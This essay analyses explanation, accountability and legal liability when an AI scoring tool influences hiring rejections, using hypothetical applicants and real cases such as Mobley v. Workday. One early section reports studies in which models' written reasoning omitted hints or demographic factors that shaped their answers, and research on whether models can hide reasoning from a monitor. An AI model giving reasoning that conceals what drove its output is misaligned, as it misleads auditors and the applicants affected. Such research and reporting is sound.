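Criteria written in advance also make it harder to tailor the requirements to a preferred applicant. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) asked people to choose between male and female applicants for jobs such as police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job needed whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex had. The discrimination disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex. In Ruth's case, if the employer had decided in advance whether unpaid supervision counted, nobody could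 have decided it later to suit the result.

### Why the AI's account may be wrong

Many tools display a reason beside the score. Ruth's screen said "limited supervisory experience", which is probably where the recruiter's wording came from.

How far to trust the reason a tool displays depends on how the tool produces it. With a simple points system, anyone can add up the points and see where the applicant lost them. For more complex statistical models, vendors often use a separate method to estimate how much each input contributed. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often give different explanations for the same prediction, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them.

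A language model can write out its reasoning, which looks more like a person's explanation and, like one, can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

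In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the same gap in hiring. They gave language models realistic recruitment tasks and varied details that suggested an applicant's race or sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. There was no sign of the bias in the models' written reasoning, so an auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed it.

More encouragingly, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, the model has difficulty hiding what it is doing from a monitor. Scoring a two-page CV is probably not that hard, so this offers an employer little reassurance. Vendors have since replaced all the models used in these tests, and the percentages for current ones may be quite different. But the tests' method is still useful for learning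 whether a factor influenced an AI's output. It involves changing that factor and checking whether the output changes.

### When the AI also writes the recruiter's reasons

Suppose the recruiter clicks "reject" and the tool then drafts a note and a letter for her to approve. The tool writes both to fit the decision, so they may not reflect what produced the score or what the recruiter thought, even though they are fluent and refer to facts in Ruth's file. If the recruiter approves them, the file will contain a justification that looks like a record of her reasons.

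This is an example of an "unowned judgment", an AI-shaped judgement that nobody is prepared to stand behind. For Ye, an AI-generated criticism in peer review may be acceptable if the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper. By that standard, the recruiter could use the AI's sentence about Ruth's experience if she had checked the dates, considered the shop and reached the same conclusion.

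It is hard to tell from the record whether the recruiter made the AI's judgement her own. A log can show that the AI wrote the sentence and that she approved it 12 seconds later. But as Ye points out, a trace of where a judgement came from can't show whether the person genuinely took responsibility for it. Approval after 12 seconds is suspicious, but a two-minute delay would prove little. Someone has to ask her which facts in the file support the sentence and what would have changed her mind. Her answers aren't enough on their own because, as choice blindness shows, people can defend positions they never held. The questions are still worth asking, since a recruiter who can't name any supporting fact does not own the judgement.

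Banning AI from the notes may only lead recruiters to hide their use of it. Ye describes newsrooms in China where journalists used generative AI widely but kept quiet about it, because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. Recruiters facing the same suspicion could paste files into a private chatbot, which would leave the employer with no record and a data protection problem. A more workable rule is to require the recruiter to write the reason herself, then let the AI correct her grammar, and store both versions. The employer should also record what the AI did, because correcting a sentence is very different from supplying the reason for a rejection.

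### What the law requires people to be told

#### The European Union

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated CK as a poor risk. The credit agency resisted explaining the assessment, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret.

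The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Where a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't make it a general rule that trade secrets are exempt from disclosure.

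Because of the word "actually", a plausible reason that had no effect on the score would not be enough. All 460 applicants below the cut-off could ask for this explanation. A recruiter read Ruth's file, so she could ask for it only if a court treated her score as the real decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

Article 86 of the AI Act would help Ruth more. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a person is involved. Someone whom such a decision significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These explanations would cover the recruiter's part as well as the AI's. The date from which Article 86 applies is open to argument, because it is outside the chapter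 on high-risk systems whose main duties the EU postponed to December 2027, but depends on that chapter to determine which systems are high-risk.

#### Lending in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender to state its main reasons specifically, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for those reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or score high enough.

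The official commentary on Regulation B covers hybrid decisions. If the scoring system rejected the application, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passed the scoring but a person refused it, the reasons must come from what the person considered. If the score was borderline and a person refused the loan after further assessment, the reasons must come from both. That last rule fits Ruth's case well, although the regulation covers only credit.

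The commentary also lets a lender find the main reasons for a score by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender then reports the factors where the applicant was furthest below average. This comparison is easy with a points system and much harder with a model in which the effect of one factor depends on the others.

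A lender may give "length of residence" as its reason for rejecting an application without saying that the period was too short or why that matters. Applicants then learn which facts counted against them but may not learn enough to object.

#### Colorado

Colorado extends a similar duty to hiring from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's bill, an employer whose AI system materially influenced a rejection must send the applicant, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. Vendors must give employers the information they reasonably need to do this. An employer can withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant if it does.

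The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required the notice to give the principal reasons "with specificity" and to describe the roles of the AI and any human reviewers. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. If a main reason was a score, the employer had to disclose the score and the data behind it. If a main reason was an inference, such as a guess about the applicant's social background from their address, the employer had to identify the inference and its source. An employer that could not explain how the system had influenced the decision would be breaking the law, even if the tool was opaque.

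The adopted rules differ from that draft in at least one respect. Staney reports that an employer has 15 days to answer an applicant who asks for more information, whereas the August draft required immediate access online, or an answer within ten business days to a request by post or email. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly cover decisions about existing accounts, so lenders also have more to do than they might expect. Because the department revised its text twice, an employer should check the adopted wording on principal reasons before copying a notice from the August examples.

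Businesses and applicants' advocates wanted opposite changes to the rules. On behalf of the Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected to naming each source of data instead of its category. Crenshaw also objected to giving people their final scores on request, because someone could use them to work out a model's logic. One score would reveal little, but a firm that submitted hundreds of slightly different applications could learn a lot.

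In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for more disclosure, including reasons specific to the decision and records of what reviewers had actually considered, so that people could identify possible errors and object to them. One model notice from the August examples tells an employee that she was refused a promotion principally because of her performance scores over six years and her technical assessment. She would know which documents to look at, but not whether the problem was one bad year or all six.

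Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's privacy rules let people ask what a system's output was, how the system processed their information to produce it, and how the business used it. Since those rules apply only where human involvement was inadequate, Ruth would probably learn less through them than the 460 would.

### Two American cases on secret scores

Courts have disagreed about whether someone must be able to check a secret calculation before an authority can act on it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Its maker would not reveal how it weighed its inputs, so Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had given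 independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including its secrecy.

The Houston school district used another secret system, EVAAS, to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. It used the scores to assess teachers and sometimes to end their employment. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district didn't check the calculations either, and it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, since changing one teacher's score could alter everyone else's. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

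The two rulings can be reconciled because the scores played different roles. In *Loomis*, the court was satisfied by accurate inputs and an independent justification, so it did not need to know how the score was produced. In Houston, the score could itself be the ground for dismissing a teacher, who could not have detected a calculation error even by checking every input. *Loomis* is weak in relying on the judge's own reasons, because a judge's statement that the score made no difference is poor evidence if people can't reliably report what influenced them.

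Neither case binds a private employer, because both depended on constitutional limits on the state. *Houston* also settled before a final judgment. Both cases are still a useful guide to what an employer should be able to do. For Ruth, the employer needs accurate inputs and real independent grounds. For the 460, whose outcomes depended only on their scores, it should be able to reproduce the calculation.

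### What to log

An employer can't reconstruct reasons from records it never kept, so the work starts before the first application arrives.

| When | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The job criteria, with doubtful points settled, such as whether unpaid work counts | Testing the justification |
| Before | The system's version, settings and instructions, the cut-off, and who chose it | Rerunning the system |
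| During | The exact data the system received for each applicant, including any file it could not open | Rerunning the system and spotting missing information |
| During | Each score and recommendation, and any reason the screen displayed | Comparing the displayed reason with the reruns |
| During | The recruiter's first judgement and a short note, the time she saw the output, and her final decision and note | Working out what moved her |
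| After | Any text that an AI drafted, the recruiter's changes and the letter sent | Checking who supplied the stated reason |
| After | Complaints, corrections and later changes to the system | Finding others with the same problem |

The software can store most of this automatically. The recruiter only has to write notes on the 40 files she reads. Before buying the tool, the employer should make sure the vendor will keep old versions available, because a vendor that updates its model every month may be unable to reproduce a score from the spring.

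More logging can cause problems. Ye warns that detailed process records can turn into surveillance, and recruiters who expect managers to study every pause will write notes to protect themselves. The records also contain a lot of personal data, so the employer needs to set a date for deleting them after any legal minimum retention period, such as Colorado's three years.

### Rerunning the system for Ruth

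The investigator begins by running the same version of the system on Ruth's original application. If the score is not about 71, the stored data or settings are wrong, and later tests would mean nothing. A system built on a language model may also give slightly different scores each time. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging 20 runs of each version of the application reduces the standard error of the difference between two versions to about 0.6 points.

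The investigator then changes one thing at a time. These results are invented:

| Version of Ruth's application | Average score |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 71 |
| The gap filled with a paid job that involved no supervision | 78 |
| A third year of paid supervision in place of other paid work, with the gap unchanged | 72 |
| The shop work described as paid | 80 |

Filling the gap raises Ruth's score from below 74, the lowest recommended score, to well above it. Adding supervisory experience raises it by only one point, which could easily be chance. The displayed reason, "limited supervisory experience", was therefore not the factor that had mattered most.

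The investigator has to choose the replacement carefully. Extending Ruth's previous job by two years, the simplest way to remove the gap, would also have doubled her paid supervision, so the investigator could not have told the two effects apart. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan similarly pointed out in 2020 that explanations that tell people what to change often assume one fact can change while the rest stay the same, which is seldom true in real life.

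Testing one change at a time can also miss a cause. If a gap and a missing certificate were each enough to keep someone below 74, correcting only one would not have got them recommended, and the investigator might conclude that neither mattered. Changing the most likely causes in pairs helps avoid this mistake. The reruns show only that the system penalised the gap in Ruth's case, not why it does so.

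This takes little work once someone has written the script. The employer could run a standard set of changes on all 500 applications before sending any letters, which would give each of the 460 a tested reason for their score.

### Comparing the reruns with the recruiter's notes

The log for Ruth's file has three entries:

- At 10:14 the recruiter chose "interview" and wrote: "Two years as team leader, then ran family shop with four staff."
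- At 10:16 the screen displayed the score of 71, no recommendation and the words "limited supervisory experience".
- At 10:17 she changed her decision to "reject" and wrote: "Less supervisory experience than others."

The second note adds no facts about Ruth and repeats the AI's wording, so the output most likely changed the recruiter's mind. A second look alone might have done so, but at the rate supposed earlier, one file in 20, second looks would account for fewer than one of her eight reversals. The output probably caused most of them, but nobody can prove that it caused Ruth's.

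The investigator should read the notes before asking the recruiter about them, and should ask what she remembers without showing her the AI's reason. Her answer may add something useful, such as a phone call she forgot to log. If her answer conflicts with the notes, the notes are usually better evidence.

The investigator still has to check whether rejecting Ruth was justified. The criteria required "three years' experience of supervising staff" and did not mention pay. On a plain reading, her work in the shop counts, and she has four years' experience. The employer might reply that it always meant paid experience, so the investigator looks at the 20 people who got interviews and finds three with less than three years of paid supervision. The employer did not apply that rule to them, so it can't use it to justify rejecting Ruth.

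### An inadequate and an adequate explanation

Most employers would send something like this:

> Thank you for your application. After careful consideration, our recruitment team has decided to proceed with candidates whose experience more closely matches our requirements.

It gives Ruth no fact she could check and does not mention the AI. Adding "in particular, your supervisory experience" would make it more specific but also more misleading, because her supervisory experience did not lower her score and she did not fail any requirement for it.

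An adequate explanation would be longer:

> An AI system scored your application 71 out of 100 and did not recommend you for interview. The lowest score it recommended was 74. Our tests show that your two years without a paid job lowered your score by about seven points. A recruiter read your application and at first decided to interview you. She changed her decision after seeing the AI's output, and noted that you had less supervisory experience than others. We checked that reason, and it does not justify the decision, because our criteria did not exclude unpaid work and we interviewed three people with less than three years of paid supervision. Our head of recruitment has approved this explanation, can answer your questions about it, and is responsible for correcting the mistake.

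The employer's lawyers may dislike how much this admits, and who would be liable for the mistake is a separate question. But an adequate explanation doesn't have to admit a mistake. If the advertisement had asked for three years of paid supervision and the employer had applied that requirement to everyone, the letter would still describe the score and the recruiter's change of mind, but it could then say, "You have two years of paid supervision. We required three, and we interviewed nobody who had less."

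## Deciding who answers for the decision

Ruth knows from the employer's letter who will answer her questions and correct the mistake, but not who is to blame for it or who would have to pay. Blame and liability are even harder to settle when nobody read the applicant's file. Suppose another applicant, Nadia, also has a two-year gap in her work history, and the AI scored her 62, below the cut-off. When the investigator rescores all 500 applications without the penalty for gaps, she ranks 33rd, so the recruiter would have read her file. More of the women than the men who applied have such gaps, so both rejections may be unlawful sex discrimination.

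### What each party controls, knows and can repair

| | Controls | Knows | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Her choices among the 40 | The files she opened and what the screen showed her | One decision, before it takes effect |
| Employer | Whether to use the system, the cut-off, the criteria and the recruiter's time | Its own applicants, and how its hires turned out | Any rejection it made, and its own process |
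| Vendor | The scoring, the data behind it and the reasons on the screen | How the scoring treats applicants across its customers | The scoring, for every customer at once |

The recruiter has the least control and knowledge, although her name is on Ruth's rejection. She could have kept to her first judgement, but she had no way of knowing that the gap had lowered the score, because the screen showed a different reason. The employer chose to run that risk when it bought the system and allowed three minutes per file. Only the vendor could have removed the penalty for the gap.

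The vendor may also know more than it will share. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American lawsuit over hiring software, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, which its lawyers had curated, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. An employer that wants to see such results should get a contractual right to them before it buys.

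### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the idea to people who work with automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

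One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Early accounts blamed human error. The operators' actions did make the accident much worse, but the panel had not shown them what they most needed to know, that the valve was still open. A presidential commission also found that the reactor's manufacturer knew of a similar incident at another plant in 1977 and had not given operators clear new instructions.

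Ruth's recruiter was in a similar position, because the information on her screen about the score was misleading and the vendor was better placed to know that. If the employer disciplines her and keeps the same software, she has served as its crumple zone.

### Whether accepting the job means accepting the blame

One might object that the recruiter took a job whose purpose was to decide. Surgeons answer for operations that depend on instruments they did not build, and few people think this unfair. If reviewers could always blame the score, they would have little reason to read the files. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) go further in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, even without being able to control or predict it.

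The proposal suits a senior manager better than a recruiter. A director who chooses the system, can stop it and is free to refuse the role can reasonably promise to answer for all 500 outcomes. A recruiter whose employer assigned her the task has not freely agreed to that, and her signature gives her no control over the scoring. Accepting a role can make someone answerable for errors she did not cause, though she is still not at fault for them.

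She is still responsible for what she could have done with the time and information she had. Her first note contradicted the reason she gave for rejecting Ruth, so she deserves some of the blame for that rejection. She deserves no blame for Nadia's rejection.

### Disparate impact: liability without intent

American discrimination law mostly avoids these questions about blame, because an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The Supreme Court first recognised this kind of liability, called disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

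Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

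Suppose 250 women and 250 men applied, and 12 women and 28 men reached the top 40. Women's success rate was 4.8%, less than half the men's 11.2%, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. When the investigator removes the gap penalty, 18 women and 22 men reach the top 40, which is good evidence that the penalty caused most of the difference. The employer would then have to justify the penalty, and Nadia could propose the same scoring without the penalty as the alternative.

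None of the steps depends on whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that even managers' subjective judgements can be the practice at issue, so an employer gains no immunity by adding or removing a recruiter. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, under a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October, using an automated tool is expressly no defence to a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing is not guaranteed to protect the employer.

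#### What changed in federal policy in 2026

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. It would narrow each step of a claim:

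- The applicant would have to show that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer would need to show only that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and selection procedures would count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
- The applicant would need particular evidence of an alternative that works equally well.

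Under that reading, Nadia could still use the reruns to satisfy the first step, but the second would become very hard, because an employer can nearly always suggest some rational purpose for preferring unbroken employment. The presumption in the employer's favour is also difficult to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress overrode a Supreme Court ruling that had left the burden of persuasion on the applicant.

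The opinion does not change the statute. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that employers can still face disparate impact claims because the opinion lacks the force of law, but that defendants will probably use its arguments. The EEOC has also asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general jointly declared disparate impact valid and enforceable in September. Nadia can therefore still sue, but she should expect less help from the federal government.

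### The cat's paw: a biased adviser and an unbiased decision-maker

Applicants may prefer to prove intentional discrimination because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages for it, but not for disparate impact. Intent is hard to prove in an AI-informed decision because the recruiter may have had no bias.

US courts already have a doctrine, called "cat's paw", for cases where an innocent decision-maker has a biased adviser. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey gets chestnuts by persuading a cat to pull them out of a fire, and the cat burns its paw.

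The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and Army reservist, had two supervisors who resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later told the head of human resources that he had violated its terms. She did not share their hostility, but she reviewed his personnel file and dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of such hostility, intends the act to cause a dismissal or similar penalty, and the act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that penalty. The law in *Staub* protects members of the armed forces, but the court noted that it is similar to Title VII, and lower courts have applied the doctrine in Title VII cases too.

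The hospital argued that the head of human resources had used her own judgement. The court replied that an independent investigation does not protect the employer if the investigation considers the biased report without establishing that the penalty was justified apart from that report. This reasoning applies well to AI advice. Ruth's recruiter read the file herself, but she relied on the AI's output, and the employer later found that nothing else justified the rejection.

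The rest of the test is much harder to apply to software. A scoring system has no hostility to women and does not intend anyone to lose an interview. Whether the doctrine can help therefore depends on finding a person behind the score:

- A manager at the employer might have set the system to penalise gaps in order to keep mothers out. *Staub* then applies fairly directly, because the manager supplied the motive and the software only passed on the effect.
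- The system might have learned the penalty from years of decisions by prejudiced managers. They had a motive, but they did not intend anything to happen to Ruth, so this claim is weak.
- The vendor might have known about the effect and left it alone. In *Mobley*, the judge dismissed claims of intentional discrimination because awareness of a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it.

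The doctrine isn't needed when a system uses an applicant's sex as an input. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found this discriminatory even though the statistics were accurate and no one was hostile to women. An employer that knowingly scored women differently would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the software had no motive.

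Courts could extend *Staub* by treating a biased output like a biased motive, but that would turn a doctrine about intent into something close to disparate impact, with larger damages. The case for this extension is stronger if courts adopt the Justice Department's narrow reading of disparate impact, since applicants such as Nadia might otherwise have no claim.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

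*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether an applicant can sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's human resources software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday go forward. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, so Workday could be liable if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated the job of rejecting or advancing candidates to its tools. Judge Rita Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from an outside recruiter doing the same job. But a spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out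 everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the choice.

Lin also considered a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that uses the tool without knowing this has not discriminated intentionally. Apparently nobody is liable, then, unless the vendor is liable as an agent.

Workday relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the federal age discrimination law. Lin answered that the reasons for that rule, such as protecting individuals with limited resources, do not apply to a company like Workday. The earlier ruling means Ruth's recruiter would not have to pay under those laws, though she could still lose her job. In Britain, by contrast, an employee who discriminates at work can be personally liable alongside the employer under the Equality Act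 2010, unless she reasonably relied on the employer's assurance that what she did was lawful.

#### The collective action and the latest rulings

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed people over 40 to join the age claim. The collective covers those whom Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 without recommending them, if the employer received that result or the system rejected them automatically. Workday had objected that its AI can't reject anyone unless the employer is involved in some way. Lin replied that the claim concerned the AI's part in the decision, which included more than automatic rejection, and did not depend on how much weight each employer gave the scores. So if someone like Ruth were over 40, having a human reviewer would not have kept her out of the collective.

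Three rulings followed in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two federal appeal courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so this point could fail on appeal.
- The May ruling kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs.
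- In June, claims under California's discrimination law survived because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday ran its screening from the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that Workday's liability under that law rests on its own conduct and does not depend on its customers being liable.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the collective and to refuse a wider class action, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings, in which Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer chooses whether to switch the features on, that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, and that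 for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Rejection alone proves little, since anyone who applies for 100 jobs will be rejected by both kinds of employer. But the matching outcomes don't show that the features had no effect. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with and without the features, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age.

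No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. The ruling on agency comes from one trial judge, who had to assume that the allegations were true, so it isn't settled law. Employers can't count on vendors to share the cost, and the ruling doesn't reduce employers' own liability.

### Whether an AI score is a consumer report

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, job applicants make a different legal argument against a vendor. According to Mills, they allege that Eightfold, which sells hiring software, gathers information from sources such as social media profiles and scores how likely applicants are to suit a job. They argue that this makes it a consumer reporting agency, like a company that runs background checks, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law.

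The federal Act covers companies that, for a fee, regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports that others use in decisions about matters such as employment. If an AI score is such a report, the employer needs the applicant's written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. If she disputes the report's accuracy, the vendor must investigate. She would not have to prove discrimination, and these rules would apply whether or not a recruiter made the final decision.

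Much may depend on where the vendor got its information. A vendor that adds data from the internet looks like a background-check company. If the vendor in the hiring example scores only what Nadia sent the employer, it can argue that it is just processing the employer's own files. Nadia's lawyers would reply that the Act covers "evaluating" information as well as assembling it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported a broad reading in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in 2025.

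If the plaintiffs won, the party that knows most about the score would owe a direct duty to the applicant. But Nadia's score contained no factual error. She did have a two-year gap, and a right to correct the facts would not remove an unfair penalty for it.

### Contracts that shift the cost

A vendor can try to pass its liability to the employer through an indemnity clause, a contract term in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. A large vendor might require every customer to pay any damages that a court awards against the vendor.

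Colorado restricts such clauses for decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's Act, courts must divide responsibility for unlawful discrimination between the employer and the vendor according to their relative fault. A contract term is void if it protects either party from paying for that party's own acts or omissions, though both can still buy insurance. Suppose a court awards Nadia $50,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. The vendor owes $20,000, and a clause requiring the employer to reimburse it would have no effect.

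The vendor is liable only if its system materially influenced the decision, and only if the employer used the system in a way the vendor intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If the employer ranked nurses with a tool sold for ranking software engineers, the vendor would not be liable under this section. It could also enforce an indemnity clause, provided it had given the employer the documentation the Act requires, including the tool's known limits.

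These rules give an employer reasons to make contradictory arguments. To avoid the Act's notices, it would argue that its recruiter decided independently of the score. To make the vendor pay a share of Ruth's damages, it would have to argue that the score influenced the recruiter. An employer that has made the first argument to the attorney general will find it hard to make the second in court. Nadia's case presents no such conflict, because the score alone determined the outcome.

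### Whom people blame

Public opinion matters separately from the law because it affects whom managers discipline and how juries react. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 participants, that used real bail cases in which a risk-scoring tool had assessed the defendant. An AI or a person advised the decision-maker in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants blamed the AI and the person about equally for the same task, and were as willing to say the AI should compensate those harmed as to say the person should. They assigned people more responsibility than AI for duties such as protecting the defendant's rights, but expected both to justify their decisions.

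An AI can't pay compensation or feel blame, so any blame placed on it may do nothing for the people harmed. Experiments on hiring suggest that this happens. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm caused it, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. The main reason was that they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. By that logic, Nadia's employer would face less outrage than if a manager had rejected her out of prejudice, although her loss is the same.

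When a person and a machine share control, the result can be closer to Elish's crumple zone. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated system shared the driving. If only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. If both did, they blamed the human more than the machine. Ruth's case also involved mistakes by both, since the AI penalised the gap and the recruiter then failed to trust her own notes.

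Reviewers may also be right to think that agreeing with the AI is safer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors less liable if they gave standard care on the AI's advice, but doctors who gave standard care after rejecting unusual advice from the AI got no similar protection. All these studies used short written scenarios, whereas real jurors would hear much more evidence and discuss it.

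#### Whether explanations move the blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations a system produces after its decision can make it harder to trace a mistake back to whoever made it. A system that seems to give reasons looks more like an agent that people can blame, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations can also make the people affected by a decision appear to have had control over it. If Nadia learns that a gap lowered her score, she or others may conclude that she should have avoided the gap, when the better question is why the vendor penalised it.

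The same reasoning applies to reviewers. A recruiter who saw only a number can say she had no way to check it. If the screen also gave a reason, she appears to have had what she needed, even if the reason was wrong. This is an argument about how people might react, not a measurement. It is a reason for the letter to say who chose the factor as well as what it was, but it doesn't justify withholding explanations.

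### One rejection among the 460 and one among the 40

| | Nadia, whose file nobody read | Ruth, whom the recruiter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Who should give reasons | The head of recruitment, with the vendor's help | The head of recruitment, after asking the recruiter why she changed her mind |
| Who may have to pay | The employer, and the vendor if a court treats it as an agent | The same, though the vendor can argue that a person decided |
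| Who can repair it | The vendor by removing the penalty, and the employer by rescoring everyone | The employer by offering an interview, and the vendor by correcting the penalty and the displayed reason |
| The recruiter's fault | None | Some |

Nadia has the simpler claim because the scoring is an identifiable practice, the reruns show its effect, and no human judgement comes between the score and the rejection. The remedy is more difficult. Without the penalty she would have reached the recruiter's list, but only half the people on it got interviews and only one got the job. A court might order the employer to stop using the penalty but award her little or no lost pay.

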